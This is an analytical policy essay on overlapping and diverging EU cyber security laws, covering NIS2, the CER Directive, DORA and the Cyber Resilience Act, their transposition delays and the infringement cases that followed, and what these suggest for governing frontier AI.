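# Overlapping cyber security and AI safety rules: what the EU's experience suggests for frontier AI governance

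## What does it mean for rules to be fragmented or incoherent?

Since 2016 the European Union has passed several laws that require companies and public bodies to secure their computer systems and report security incidents to the authorities. One law covers critical sectors such as energy and health, another covers banks, and another covers connected products sold in shops. A single firm can easily fall under several of these laws, which do not always share definitions, deadlines or a supervising authority. In *Towards international coherence of cybersecurity regulations* (2026), the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, counted more than 120 EU legislative instruments, adopted or proposed since 2020, with provisions on cyber security.

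Developers of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, now face their own accumulation of rules and commitments, including the EU's AI Act, state laws in California, New York and Illinois, and voluntary commitments to the White House. The EU has several more years of experience with overlapping rules in the neighbouring field of cyber security, so its record is a natural place to look for warnings. People who complain about such rules tend to use "fragmented", "overlapping" and "incoherent" interchangeably, so we need to distinguish these terms to interpret that record.

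### Overlap, divergence, conflict and gap

Official bodies define fragmentation differently. The OECD uses the word where jurisdictions or sectors have varying, and sometimes conflicting, rules for the same or similar activities. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, uses it more narrowly. Its *Fragmentation, Overlap, and Duplication* (2015) defines fragmentation as the involvement of more than one federal agency in the same broad area, which may be sensible. The wider sense is more useful for comparing cyber security with AI. In this sense, rules are fragmented when several rules or authorities govern the same matter and nobody has made them fit together. That can happen in four ways.

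- *Overlap*: two or more rules apply to the same firm, product or event. A water company that its government has designated as critical must assess its risks under both the CER Directive, the 2022 EU law on the resilience of critical entities to physical and other disruption, and NIS2, the 2022 directive on cyber security in 18 critical sectors.
- *Divergence*: rules with the same aim differ in content. Two countries may both require "incident reporting" and, according to Wilton Park's *Taxonomy* (2026), a note from a British conference forum, define a reportable incident very differently.
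- *Conflict*: a firm cannot obey one rule without breaking another. This would happen if one country ordered a company to keep its access logs for two years and a second country ordered it to delete the same logs after six months.
- *Gap*: no rule covers the matter. If an incident falls outside the scope of one country's reporting law, the authorities there may never hear of it, a problem that the OECD describes as a blind spot.

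Rules are usually most burdensome when they both overlap and diverge, as when one break-in at a company triggers two laws with different definitions and deadlines. Overlap alone can add little work, because one document may satisfy two laws that require the same facts at the same time. Divergence between countries' laws adds little work for a firm that operates in only one country.

All four differ from complexity. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which covers the security of products with digital elements, sorts products by risk. Most manufacturers may assess their own products, while makers of critical products need an outside auditor. These rules are complicated, but they belong to one scheme and don't contradict each other. Two one-page statutes can still contradict each other, so shortening a law doesn't resolve its conflicts with related laws.

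The *Better Regulation Guidelines* (2021) of the European Commission, the EU's executive, require evaluators to judge every law on five criteria: effectiveness, efficiency, relevance, coherence and the value that EU action adds. Coherence means how well the parts of a policy work together, both within one law and between that law and others. When the Commission examines several related laws together, in a "fitness check", it looks for overlaps, gaps and inconsistencies, as well as excessive burdens and obsolete measures. The EU therefore has an official procedure for finding incoherence, but it is mainly for laws that have been in force long enough to produce evidence of their effects.

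### Directives, regulations and what happens when they clash

How far national rules can diverge depends a good deal on the form of the EU law behind them. The European Union's *Types of legislation* page defines a regulation as a binding law that applies in its entirety across the EU. The rules on roaming charges for travellers are an example. A directive sets a goal and leaves each member state to write its own law to reach it. For example, the working time directive sets mandatory rest periods and a limit on the working week, according to EUR-Lex's *European Union directives*.

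Transposition means writing a directive into national law. Every directive has a deadline by which governments must send the European Commission the text of their national measures. Delay leaves citizens and businesses unsure which rules apply.

An EU directive is designed to let countries reach a common goal through their own institutions, so we should expect 27 slightly different national laws. The differences become a problem when they defeat the purpose of having a shared law, for example when a company with offices in six countries has to run six compliance programmes for one set of computers.

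If a government misses the deadline for transposing a directive, or transposes it wrongly, the European Commission can start infringement proceedings. Its *Infringement procedure* page describes the steps. The Commission sends a letter of formal notice, and the government usually has two months to reply. If the Commission still thinks the country is in breach, it may send a reasoned opinion, a formal request to comply, again usually within two months. It may then refer the case to the Court of Justice, although most cases settle before then. If the government failed to notify its transposition measures on time, the Commission may ask for penalties at this first referral. For other breaches, it proposes them only if the country loses, still does not comply, and ends up in court again. The penalties can be a lump sum, a daily payment or both.

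The procedure is slow and, more importantly here, can only be used against countries that break EU law. If two governments transpose a directive correctly but differently, the Commission has no case against either.

Lawyers already have a principle for overlap between two laws, *lex specialis*, under which a more specific law displaces a general one on the same matter. NIS2 makes this conditional. Under Article 4, in *The NIS 2 Directive, Final Text*, a sector's own EU law applies in place of NIS2 only if its requirements are at least "equivalent in effect". Its security requirements must be at least equivalent to those in NIS2. For incident reports, it must impose equivalent duties to notify and must also give the national authorities or the CSIRTs (the computer security incident response teams that every member state maintains) immediate access to the notifications. The standard example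 is DORA, the EU regulation on the digital resilience of financial firms. According to the law blog Inside Privacy, the clause is meant to spare firms in regulated sectors from duplicate obligations. But it only works after somebody has compared the two laws and decided that they are equivalent, and the Commission had to issue guidance on how to do that.

### Ruohonen's nine potential incoherencies

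Carrapico and Barrinha asked whether the EU acts coherently on cyber security in *The EU as a Coherent (Cyber)Security Actor?* (2017), well before most of these laws existed. Jukka Ruohonen asked the same question about the newer laws in *The Incoherency Risk in the EU's New Cyber Security Policies* (2024). He calls a policy coherent when its components work well together, and borrows two ways of dividing up the concept.

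One, from the evaluation of development policy, goes by whose policies have to agree:

- *Internal coherence* is a matter of one EU policy and whether its goals, methods and procedures are consistent.
- *Intra-country coherence* is a matter of one member state and whether its various policies add up to a consistent contribution at EU level.
- *Inter-country coherence* is a matter of several member states and whether their policies are consistent with one another.

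The other way to classify coherence is by direction. Vertical coherence is alignment between the EU and its member states, so a country that transposes a directive wrongly creates a vertical incoherence. Horizontal coherence is alignment between equals, either two member states or two agencies at the same level of government. It breaks down when two countries interpret a directive differently, or when a data protection authority, a cyber security authority and a police force in the same country all have to deal with one data breach and nobody has settled who does what.

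According to Ruohonen, a typical sign of internal incoherence is high transaction costs, meaning the money and time spent on finding information, monitoring and administrative support. These costs should fall as the people involved learn. Ruohonen also observes that a legislature can amend a policy fairly easily, at least in theory, but an agency with staff and a building tends to stay, as does a large shared computer system. A planning mistake can therefore remain after the law that contained it is gone.

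Ruohonen applies this to two policies that were already law, the CER Directive and NIS2, and two that were then still proposals, the Cyber Resilience Act and the Cyber Solidarity Act, which deals with joint response to cyber crises. Ruohonen identifies nine potential incoherencies.

| What might go wrong | Policy | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| Member states transpose the directives differently | CER Directive, NIS2 | Horizontal |
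| Countries run staff background checks differently, through agencies other than those that receive incident reports | CER Directive, NIS2 | Horizontal |
| The lists of critical entities under the two directives fall out of step, or firms do the same risk assessment twice | CER Directive, NIS2 | Horizontal |
| Sectors and products outside the "critical" category get too little attention, or the category is too wide to enforce evenly | CER Directive, NIS2, Cyber Resilience Act | Horizontal |
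| New crisis bodies duplicate the established network of CSIRTs | NIS2, Cyber Solidarity Act | Horizontal |
| A country in crisis distrusts those who run or staff the EU's emergency cyber reserve, or help comes too late | Cyber Solidarity Act | Both |
| Shared centres for detecting attacks founder on unclear data-sharing rules, distrust or incompatible technology | Cyber Solidarity Act | Vertical |
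| Reports of unpatched flaws sent to ENISA, the EU's cyber security agency, spread too widely | Cyber Resilience Act | Vertical |
| EU-level administration becomes so crowded that roles blur and funding schemes fail to line up | All four | Both |

Most of these entries are cases of overlap or divergence. A few are gaps, such as the lack of provisions on how EU agencies should share data with national detection centres. The list contains no conflicts in the strict sense, where obeying one law means breaking another. Ruohonen mostly uses the word "conflicts" for bureaucratic competition between agencies over staff and roles. The last entry comes close to treating complexity itself as incoherence, which is a weaker complaint than the others.

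None of the nine is about a company having to report one incident to several authorities, even though the OECD names incident reporting among the areas where European institutions see a need for more coherence. This is partly because Ruohonen leaves out cyber crime, cyber defence, DORA and most of data protection law, and much of the double reporting arises between those laws and NIS2.

Ruohonen's list comes from interpretive policy analysis, a critical reading of the policies against their stated aim, which Ruohonen contrasts with cost-benefit analysis. It doesn't draw on interviews with regulators or data on firms. Ruohonen chose the word "risk" for the title because member states had yet to put the policies into practice, and says that the problems may never materialise. Two of the four texts could also still change when Ruohonen wrote, though the EU has since adopted both. Ruohonen also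 expects the four policies to strengthen European cyber security significantly, despite their faults. The OECD cites the paper in support of an unqualified claim that uncoordinated lawmaking leads to divergence over time. Ruohonen's argument supports only the weaker claim that divergence is likely enough to watch for.

Some of the entries would also be hard to disprove. The worry about critical sectors is that the directives name too few or too many, and almost any outcome could be taken to confirm one or the other. The prediction about transposition is much easier to check, since one can compare the national laws.

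### Is incoherence a planning error?

Ruohonen concedes a deeper objection in the conclusion. Research on policy coherence tends to assume that better planning would make policies fit together, so it overlooks the political struggles that made them incoherent. Ruohonen's source is *The (anti-)politics of policy coherence for sustainable development in the Netherlands*, a study of Dutch development policy by Yunita, Biermann and colleagues (2022). Using documents and interviews, they found that the arrangements meant to resolve incoherence made disagreements about goals look apolitical.

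Brand, Furness and Keijzer (2021), in *Promoting Policy Coherence within the 2030 Agenda Framework*, point out that the planner's view assumes people can calculate the trade-offs between policies, will agree on what those trade-offs are, and will not need to use power to push the solution through. They study the UN's development goals, which include both reducing poverty through economic growth and cutting carbon emissions. Coordination cannot remove the tension between these two aims. They suggest asking first whether the parties could negotiate a trade-off, perhaps with different incentives. If not, the obstacle is probably the balance of power among the parties, and a better process will not remove it.

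Cairney (2025), in *Why perfect policy coherence is unattainable (and may be ill-advised)*, goes further and defends some fragmentation. Cairney used a review of 705 texts to compile what advocates of coherence ask for, and found that their demands conflict. Some want firm direction from the centre, while others want collaboration from below. Separate agencies are also useful because they build up specialist knowledge, keep the number of people who must trust one another manageable, and spread power across more than one office.

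The evidence that coherence brings benefits is thin, at least in the fields that have studied it most. *National policy coherence counts for reducing inequality* (Browne, Dzebo and colleagues, 2026) calls the evidence slim for climate and development policy, and presents its own data as the first systematic comparison across countries. Faus Onbagi and Dombrowsky (2026), in *Constructing policy (in)coherence in Germany's energy transition*, observe that even scholars who take the politics seriously often still treat coherence as good in itself.

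All of this literature is about development, climate and similar policies, so it applies to cyber security only by analogy, though the analogy is fair in places. Member states resisted sending details of unpatched flaws to ENISA partly because of national security. The compromise that followed was a deliberate bargain, even if it may look untidy. Background checks on staff are similar, since they rely on police and intelligence services that governments are reluctant to pool.

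I doubt the objection reaches everything on the list, though.

Nobody gains when two laws require the same risk assessment in different formats, or when legislators working in different years define "incident" slightly differently. The OECD lists seven causes of fragmentation in cyber security. Three of them reflect real disagreements: national sovereignty, economic protectionism and differing tolerance for risk. Two others, the lack of common definitions and the habit of legislating in a hurry after a crisis, look more like failures of planning. The last two, older sector-by-sector rules and the large number of regulators with overlapping mandates, could be either, depending on whether someone has an interest in keeping them.

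### From a list of risks to a test

The cause of a failure therefore matters as much as the failure itself, both for deciding whether anyone can fix it and for deciding whether it will turn up in another field. Before any item on Ruohonen's list can serve as a warning for AI, it has to face three questions:

1. What would cause the failure?
2. Did it happen in EU cyber security, and how good is the evidence?
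3. Is the same cause present in frontier AI?

National versions of NIS2 diverge because it is a directive, which each country has to transpose into its own law. The AI Act is a regulation, so its obligations on developers need no transposition and can't diverge for that reason. American states have no common text to transpose, but their AI laws can still diverge because each state writes its own. Even when a cause of trouble is present in AI, it is a poor reason for alarm if the same cause was present in European cyber security for years and the trouble never came.

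## How did EU cyber security law come to overlap?

The EU adopted its seven main cyber security laws between 2016 and 2024. They overlap largely because some regulate organisations and another regulates products, and both kinds of law can apply to the same software. A bank's phone app, for example, is a product, but it is also part of the bank's computer systems and handles personal data.

### The laws in order of adoption

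The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the oldest law below, requires organisations to secure the personal data they process, though it isn't primarily about cyber security.

| Law and adoption date | What it regulates | Whom it binds | Form | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, April 2016 | Personal data | Organisations that process personal data | Regulation | Applied from May 2018 |
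| NIS Directive, July 2016 | Entities in essential sectors, and some digital services | Operators that each government identified; cloud providers, search engines and online marketplaces | Directive | National laws due May 2018; NIS2 has since replaced it |
| Cybersecurity Act, April 2019 | Certification of products, services and processes; the role of ENISA | ENISA, and firms that seek a certificate | Regulation | In force June 2019 |
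| NIS2, December 2022 | Entities in 18 critical sectors | Mostly medium and large organisations, plus those designated under the CER Directive | Directive | National laws due October 2024 |
| CER Directive, December 2022 | Entities that provide essential services, against physical and other disruption | Critical entities that each government designates | Directive | National laws due October 2024 |
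| DORA, December 2022 | The financial sector | Banks, insurers and other financial firms, and their most critical technology suppliers | Regulation | Applied from January 2025 |
| Cyber Resilience Act, October 2024 | Products with digital elements | Manufacturers, importers and distributors | Regulation | In force December 2024; duties phased in to December 2027 |
| Cyber Solidarity Act, December 2024 | Crises | Mainly EU bodies and member states | Regulation | In force February 2025 |

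A law can be in force for years before most of its duties apply. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, manufacturers have had to report exploited flaws and severe incidents since 11 September 2026, but the main obligations start on 11 December 2027, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation*.

The EU is also still changing the older laws. In January 2025 it extended certification to managed security services, in which a firm runs security for others. A year later the Commission proposed a revised Cybersecurity Act and amendments to NIS2, partly to simplify compliance, according to its *EU cybersecurity policies* page.

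### Which laws apply to a bank with an app and a cloud service?

Take a large bank that offers its customers a mobile app and also owns a subsidiary that rents out cloud computing to other businesses. Four laws impose substantial duties on this group:

- *DORA* applies to the bank as a financial firm. It covers the bank's computer systems, including those behind the app, and takes the place of NIS2's main duties for the bank itself.
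- *NIS2* applies to the subsidiary, because the directive covers cloud providers of medium size and above.
- *The Cyber Resilience Act* applies to the bank as the manufacturer of the app.
- *The GDPR* applies to both companies wherever they process personal data.

The other laws matter less here. The CER Directive's main duties don't apply to digital infrastructure, including cloud providers, because NIS2 already covers the physical security of their systems, as *The NIS 2 Directive, Final Text* explains. The CER Directive makes a similar exception for banks. The Cybersecurity Act matters if the subsidiary wants a certificate for its cloud service, and the Cyber Solidarity Act matters in a major crisis.

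The Cyber Resilience Act can treat a bank as a manufacturer. The Commission's non-binding guidance of July 2026 classifies banking apps as products with digital elements, according to *EU Commission sets out details of the Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a summary by the law firm Noerr. *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, a note by the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, explains that the Commission counts an app that users download onto a phone as a product, but not software that runs remotely and that users only access. A bank's app is therefore a regulated product, but the website where customers can check the same balance is not.

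Under the European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024), the product also extends beyond the phone to include remote data processing that the manufacturer designed and that the app needs to work. The Act gives the example of an application programming interface, through which an app requests data from a company's servers. DORA already covers those servers.

EU cyber security laws impose many similar duties. *Guidance on the interplay between DORA and the Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), by the Association for Financial Markets in Europe (AFME), a bank lobby group, compares the two laws. *Risks and Compliance with the EU's Core Cyber Security Legislation* (Ruohonen, Nielsen and Skórczynski, 2025) covers the risk provisions of NIS2 and the GDPR, among other laws. Three duties come up repeatedly.

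| Duty | DORA (the bank) | Cyber Resilience Act (the app) | NIS2 (the cloud subsidiary) | GDPR (personal data) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk analysis | Assess risks to business functions and IT assets | Assess risks to the product from planning to maintenance | Analyse risks to its systems, using an "all-hazards approach" | Weigh risks to people's rights, with a formal assessment if the risk is high |
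| Supply chain security | Check that suppliers handle flaws; track third-party software libraries | Identify and document the app's components | Include supply chain security among ten minimum measures | Use only data processors that offer sufficient guarantees |
| Vulnerability handling | Scan systems, set deadlines for patches and record the results | Fix flaws without delay and publish information about fixed flaws | Handle and disclose vulnerabilities | Test security measures regularly, with no separate procedure for flaws |

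Suppose researchers find a flaw in an open-source library that the bank uses both in the app and on its servers. Under DORA, the bank must already be tracking the library. It must now decide how urgent the patch is, install it by a deadline and record the result. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, it must list the library among the app's components, fix the flaw without delay and disclose it afterwards. Even if one patch fixes both the app and the servers, the bank's compliance staff may have to document it twice.

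AFME argues that banks already hold the information the Cyber Resilience Act requires, though in a different format and for their whole IT architecture. It wants the Commission to exempt banks from duplicate requirements, or at least to accept evidence of DORA compliance. The German Banking Industry Committee (2026), which represents the country's banking associations, also complained to the Commission about significant overlap.

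The side-by-side comparison is good evidence that DORA and the Cyber Resilience Act overlap considerably, but weaker evidence that an assessment under DORA could replace one under the Cyber Resilience Act. The Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to consider how people will foreseeably use a product, and for how long. A bank could study the threats to its payment systems thoroughly and still overlook what happens when a customer runs its app on an old phone.

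Banks' representatives go further and overstate the overlap in AFME's *Joint statement on duplication in the Cyber Resilience Act*, claiming that the two laws have the same scope because a bank cannot separate its products from the systems they run on. According to the act's preamble, its rules on remote processing do not require a manufacturer to manage the risks to its network and information systems as a whole, whereas DORA does require this of a bank.

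The number of products involved is uncertain too. AFME's 2026 briefing urges the Commission to confirm that mobile banking apps are the only financial services products the act covers. Another AFME paper also lists payment cards, card terminals and cash machines. If the longer list is right, the overlap would be much larger, although a bank that simply buys its cash machines isn't their manufacturer.

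Most of this double work hasn't begun, because the act's rules on risk assessment and vulnerability handling don't apply until December 2027. The Commission could still reduce it by accepting the same evidence under both laws.

### What the mapping studies found

Ruohonen, Nielsen and Skórczynski studied five laws: the GDPR, the Cybersecurity Act, NIS2, the CER Directive and the Cyber Resilience Act. They read the provisions on risk closely and classified each law along six dimensions. These included whether the law covers only man-made threats or also natural hazards, and whether it deals with technical, organisational, human or national security.

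Ruohonen and colleagues found that the five laws mostly converge. All five treat risk as the probability of an event combined with its impact, and NIS2, the CER Directive and the Cyber Resilience Act share a definition of risk. The researchers therefore suggest that a firm could cover the overlapping requirements of these three laws with a single risk analysis, then deal with the rest case by case.

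The laws differ more in what they protect. The GDPR protects people, the Cybersecurity Act and the Cyber Resilience Act protect products and their users, and NIS2 and the CER Directive protect critical infrastructure. This limits how well a single risk analysis can cover them all, because a risk that is minor under one law can be severe under another. For example, a leak of customers' addresses from the bank's app might seriously harm some customers without disrupting the payment system.

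The finding of convergence also warrants caution. Two laws can define risk identically and still require separate documents, and the study didn't examine what firms have to submit. Some of its classifications are debatable too. For example, Ruohonen and colleagues class NIS2 as covering only man-made risks, even though it requires an "all-hazards approach".

They also left out DORA because it applies to a single sector. None of the five laws they compared explicitly mentions residual risk, the risk that remains after a firm has taken precautions, and they count this shared omission as a form of convergence. But DORA's detailed rules require banks to monitor residual risk, according to AFME. Including DORA would therefore have turned one point of agreement into a difference.

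A second study, *Uncovering challenges of cybersecurity cross-regulation in EU legislation* (Canavese, Ferreira and colleagues, 2026), compared NIS2, the Cybersecurity Act, the Cyber Resilience Act, the AI Act and the Radio Equipment Directive, which covers wireless devices. It then applied the five laws to three real types of system: a power plant that uses AI, a drone delivery service and a system that helps doctors make clinical decisions.

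All five laws are relevant to the power plant:

- The operator must manage cyber risks and report incidents under NIS2.
- The provider of AI that balances the grid or predicts when turbines need maintenance must meet the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems.
- The manufacturers of the plant's routers and controllers must secure them under the Cyber Resilience Act.
- The makers and importers of any wireless equipment must follow the Radio Equipment Directive.
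- The national regulator will probably require the operator to buy products with certificates under the Cybersecurity Act.

The five laws that apply to the power plant mostly bind different companies, and they can support one another. NIS2 requires the operator to check its suppliers' security, which is easier if the manufacturers have already secured their products under the Cyber Resilience Act. Canavese and colleagues say the laws generally reinforce one another, but warn that different thresholds, procedures and timescales complicate day-to-day work. The bank in the earlier example has a harder time than the power plant because it is both the operator and the manufacturer.

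Canavese and colleagues chose their three cases to represent systems in use, so the cases show how the laws can combine but not how often they do. Their comparison, too, omits DORA, which means neither study can be used to check the banks' claims about their apps.

### Do the OECD's explanations fit the EU?

The OECD's seven drivers of fragmentation are meant to apply to cyber security rules anywhere, but some fit the EU's history much better than others.

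**Sector-by-sector rules and older laws.** The sector-by-sector part of this driver fits the EU well, since DORA is a separate law for one sector. The part about older laws fits less well, because the EU has often repealed the kind of outdated frameworks that the OECD warns may stay in place. The European Union's *NIS 2 Directive* (2022) repealed the 2016 directive, the CER Directive repealed a 2008 directive on critical infrastructure, and the Cybersecurity Act repealed ENISA's previous founding regulation.

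**Many regulators with overlapping mandates** could also explain the overlap. AFME's *The EU's Cybersecurity Agenda* (2023) points out that DORA came from the Commission's department for financial services, while the cyber security laws for all sectors came from its department for digital policy. But separate departments don't always produce laws that clash. DORA and NIS2 came from different departments, and the legislators still included a rule for deciding which one applies.

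**Uncoordinated timing and lawmaking after crises.** Timing seems to have mattered. The EU adopted NIS2, the CER Directive and DORA on the same day, 14 December 2022, and included provisions that settle many of the overlaps. The Cyber Resilience Act came almost two years later, and its overlap with DORA is the one banks still complain about.

Still, the legislators had plenty of warning. DORA was nearly final when the Commission proposed the Cyber Resilience Act in September 2022, and AFME publicly objected to the overlap in August 2023, over a year before the act was adopted. According to AFME, some people in the EU institutions weren't very worried, because they thought banks were already carrying out the checks and the extra burden would be small. AFME replied that a single service can depend on hundreds of applications and processes. If its account is right, the overlap was partly a deliberate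 choice, and better timing alone would not have prevented it.

There is less evidence that the overlap came from panic after a crisis. NIS2 followed a review of the 2016 directive, and the Cyber Resilience Act followed a strategy that the EU published in December 2020. The Cyber Solidarity Act comes closest to a crisis measure, since the Commission proposed it the year after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

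**A lack of common definitions.** The evidence for this explanation is mixed. Ruohonen and colleagues found that three of the laws share a definition of risk, so legislators were able to reuse each other's terms. But the researchers also found that the Cyber Resilience Act doesn't define words such as "imminent" and "systemic", which help determine how far a warning should spread. Vague terms make overlaps harder to manage, but they don't explain why two laws apply to the same app.

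National sovereignty mostly explains differences between countries. Member states may not add their own security requirements for selling products that the Cyber Resilience Act covers, but they may set stricter rules for the products that critical organisations use. The act also leaves national security to them. Sovereignty does not explain the overlap between DORA and the Cyber Resilience Act, which are both EU regulations.

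**Different views of the threat.** Banks regard themselves as the main target of cyber attacks, which is plausibly why the financial sector got its own detailed law. But the chronology can't confirm this, because a powerful financial regulator might have wanted a separate law anyway.

**Economic protectionism** has the least support as a cause of the existing overlaps. In 2023, AFME objected to proposals that would favour European suppliers when certifying cloud services. The Commission's 2026 proposal for a revised Cybersecurity Act also targets risks from suppliers outside the EU. But these disputes are about who may supply technology, and banking apps would fall under both DORA and the Cyber Resilience Act even without these disputes.

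The most basic cause may be one that the list does not include separately, which is that the EU regulates organisations, products and data in different laws, and one app involves all three. Even if a single department drafted every law on the same day, it would have to decide whether to exempt the banking app from one of the laws, accept the same evidence under both, or require the bank to comply twice.

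### The case for having several laws

Securing an organisation and securing a product are different problems, and a law that addresses one may do nothing about the other. A bank with secure systems can still release an app full of flaws, and a well-designed router does little to protect a hospital that never changes the default password.

Before the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU had no general security requirements for all products with digital elements. Existing laws covered only some products, and the EU describes the result in the act's preamble as a "legislative patchwork" that created uncertainty and unnecessary costs. The EU could have avoided the overlap with DORA by exempting banking apps. Dropping the whole act would also have avoided it, but left many baby monitors, smart locks and connected toys without comprehensive security rules.

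The newer laws have also made national rules more alike. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, a company that sells a connected product in all 27 member states will have one set of security requirements to meet before sale, because governments may not add their own. However, the act also adds an overlap for banks that have apps.

NIS2 similarly improves on the 2016 directive, which largely let governments decide which organisations it covered. Governments also had wide discretion over security and reporting duties, and the EU's review found that they used it in significantly different ways, according to *The NIS 2 Directive, Final Text*. NIS2 covers most medium and large organisations in the sectors it lists, so governments have much less freedom to leave out a large hospital or energy company.

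The legislators had an interest in describing the old rules as inadequate. But the OECD, which is generally critical of fragmentation, also concludes that the two NIS directives made European rules significantly more coherent. Before 2016, national regimes were largely uncoordinated and some countries had none. The OECD bases its conclusion on the content of the laws and doesn't measure how governments enforce them. It also expects some differences to persist, because NIS2 is still a directive.

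## Why do EU cyber rules differ between member states?

A company that runs hospitals in four EU countries can face four different sets of rules under the same directive, partly because some governments write the directive into national law years after others. A directive also leaves governments choices, so their laws would differ even if they all passed them on the same day.

### Who missed the deadlines?

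Member states had to transpose NIS2 into national law by 17 October 2024. Only four did so in time, according to Brussels Signal's *EU takes France and Spain to court over cybersecurity law delay*. Six weeks later the European Commission opened proceedings against the other 23. Its announcement, *Commission calls on 23 Member States to fully transpose the NIS2 Directive* (2024), lists every member state except Belgium, Croatia, Italy and Lithuania.

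| Step | Date | Time since the deadline | Member states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter of formal notice | 28 November 2024 | 6 weeks | 23 |
| Reasoned opinion | 7 May 2025 | Almost 7 months | 19 |
| Referral to the Court of Justice | 8 July 2026 | Almost 21 months | 4 |

Euronews' *Eight EU countries still missing cyber rules for critical sectors* (2025) listed eight member states that still lacked these rules in August 2025. The count was too low because it left out Germany, whose law took effect only in December 2025.

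The last four were Ireland, Spain, France and the Netherlands. The European Commission asked the Court to impose a lump sum on each, plus daily penalties until they notify complete transposition (*July infringements package*, 2026).

The CER Directive had the same deadline as NIS2, and Agence Europe's *Critical infrastructure and network security, Commission opens infringement proceedings* (2024) reported that the Commission opened proceedings over both on the same day. On 29 April 2026 the Commission referred Bulgaria, Spain, France, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Poland and Sweden to the Court over the CER Directive. None of the seven had transposed any part of it, according to the Commission's notice, reproduced in EUbusiness' *April 2026 EU infringements package* (2026). Article 6 of the directive gave governments until 17 July 2026, less than three months after the referral, to identify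 their critical entities.

A milder version of this problem can occur with regulations. DORA applies directly to banks, but governments still had to provide for penalties and notify the European Commission of them by 17 January 2025. In July 2026 the Commission sent formal notices to Spain, France and Latvia because they still hadn't notified it of all these measures. Banks in those countries had to follow DORA all along, though it may have been less clear what would happen if they didn't. The AI Act is a regulation that also relies partly on national authorities, so it could face similar delays.

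### Why were governments late?

Member states often miss transposition deadlines, but they were unusually slow to catch up on NIS2. The July 2026 package allows a rough comparison with two other directives, on intelligent transport systems and on protecting workers from asbestos. In each case, a little over five months passed between the formal notices and the reasoned opinions.

| Directive | Formal notices | Resolved before the reasoned opinions |
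|---|---|---|
| Intelligent transport systems | 20 | 10 |
| Asbestos at work | 10 | 4 |
| NIS2 | 23 | 4 |

The comparison suggests that NIS2 was unusually hard to turn into national law. However, three directives are a small sample, and the other two amend older laws, which may make them easier to transpose.

**Weak capacity** is the most obvious explanation. NIS2 covers far more organisations than the 2016 directive did. In France, the number of organisations with cyber security duties should rise from 500 to between 15,000 and 18,000, according to *Cybersécurité* (2026), a report by the French parliament's television channel, LCP. Each government has to find the organisations covered and prepare an agency to supervise them.

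But France and the Netherlands have large, well-funded administrations, and the Commission took both to court over both directives. Forrester's *Brussels Takes Seven Member States To Court Over CER* argues that the CER delays are structural, because the directive involves several ministries, overlaps with existing national rules and leaves definitions open. Its evidence is that five of the seven countries usually transpose directives well. That is doubtful for at least Spain, which the Commission also took to court in July 2026 over a banking directive that every other member state had declared fully transposed.

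**Elections** explain less of the delays than they seem to. France held an early parliamentary election in the summer of 2024, a few months before the deadline, and no party won a majority. In Germany and Ireland, political upheaval may have lengthened the delays but didn't start them. Both governments had already missed the deadline when Germany's governing coalition collapsed in November 2024 and Ireland held its general election at the end of that month.

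**Constitutional structure** doesn't explain the timing well either. Belgium met the deadline even though it is a federal country, where sharing power with the regions might be expected to slow things down. France was among the last, despite being highly centralised.

Deliberate choices mattered in France. The government put NIS2 into a broader bill on critical infrastructure, as Brussels Signal reports, so a dispute about one part could hold up the rest, and this seems to have happened. In October 2026 the National Assembly postponed its debate again. *La loi NIS2 encore reportée, nouveau camouflet pour la cybersécurité en France* (Boero, 2026) attributes the delay to a crowded agenda and a disagreement over encryption, which more civil servants would not have resolved.

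The directive itself may be partly to blame for the delays. The Record's *EU takes member states to court over unimplemented cybersecurity law* reports that officials attributed them partly to the directive's lack of legal clarity and the difficulty of complying with it. Governments have an interest in blaming the directive, but so many were late that a problem with the directive is more plausible than 23 unrelated national failures.

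### What did the infringement cases achieve?

Between November 2024 and July 2026, the number of governments facing Commission action over NIS2 fell from 23 to four. It is unclear how much the Commission's action contributed, because every government already had a legal duty to act and many were already drafting laws. According to The Record, countries rarely pay fines in such cases. They usually pass the required law while the case is under way, and the Commission then withdraws the case. The threat of fines may therefore work even though the Court seldom imposes them.

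The Commission was slow to act on that threat. The deadline in its reasoned opinions passed in July 2025, and the Commission waited another year before going to court.

What the four governments did around that time gives mixed evidence:

- *The Netherlands* brought its NIS2 and CER laws into effect on 15 August 2026, five weeks after the NIS2 referral. But the lower house had approved both in April, according to Telecompaper's *NIS2, CER laws to take effect in Netherlands from 15 August*, so the July referral can't have prompted them.
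- *France* has moved since the referral, though not quickly. The National Assembly passed the bill by 464 votes to 64 on 17 November 2026, after the October postponement, which came when the court case was already pending. Members of both chambers then still had to agree on a joint text.
- *Ireland* published a draft bill in 2024, and the government was still describing work on it as "ongoing" in the summer of 2026, according to Law Society Gazette's *Ireland referred to CJEU over cyber bill* (2026). Irish Legal News' *National Cyber Security Bill 2026 published* reported on 2 December that the cabinet had approved the bill for publication. The responsible minister had expected to notify the Commission by the end of the year, which would leave parliament less than a month.
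- *Spain's* government approved a draft in January 2025, but the country still had no law when the Commission went to court.

The sums at stake are small for a government. Ireland faces a €2.8m penalty, according to an Irish Times article that draws on the professional services firm Aon (*Ireland facing €2.8m penalty plus daily fines*, 2026). Daily penalties could eventually make delay much more expensive, but only after the Court has ruled.

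Organisations can also be slow to comply after a law is passed. *Helft organisaties mist deadline registratie Cyberbeveiligingswet (NIS2)* (Monterie, 2026) reports that two days before the Dutch law took effect, 2,942 organisations had registered, roughly a third of the 8,000 to 10,000 expected. France plans to phase in compliance and aims to finish by the end of 2028, according to *Les députés adoptent de nouvelles règles pour des milliers d'organisations* (Musset, 2026). French organisations may therefore reach the standard four years after the EU's deadline, even if the Commission drops its case long before then.

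### Why would the laws differ even if everyone were on time?

NIS2 is a *minimum harmonisation* directive. Under Article 5, member states must meet its requirements but may adopt stricter ones that are compatible with other EU law. The CER Directive also allows stricter national rules, but the Cyber Resilience Act's rules for selling products do not.

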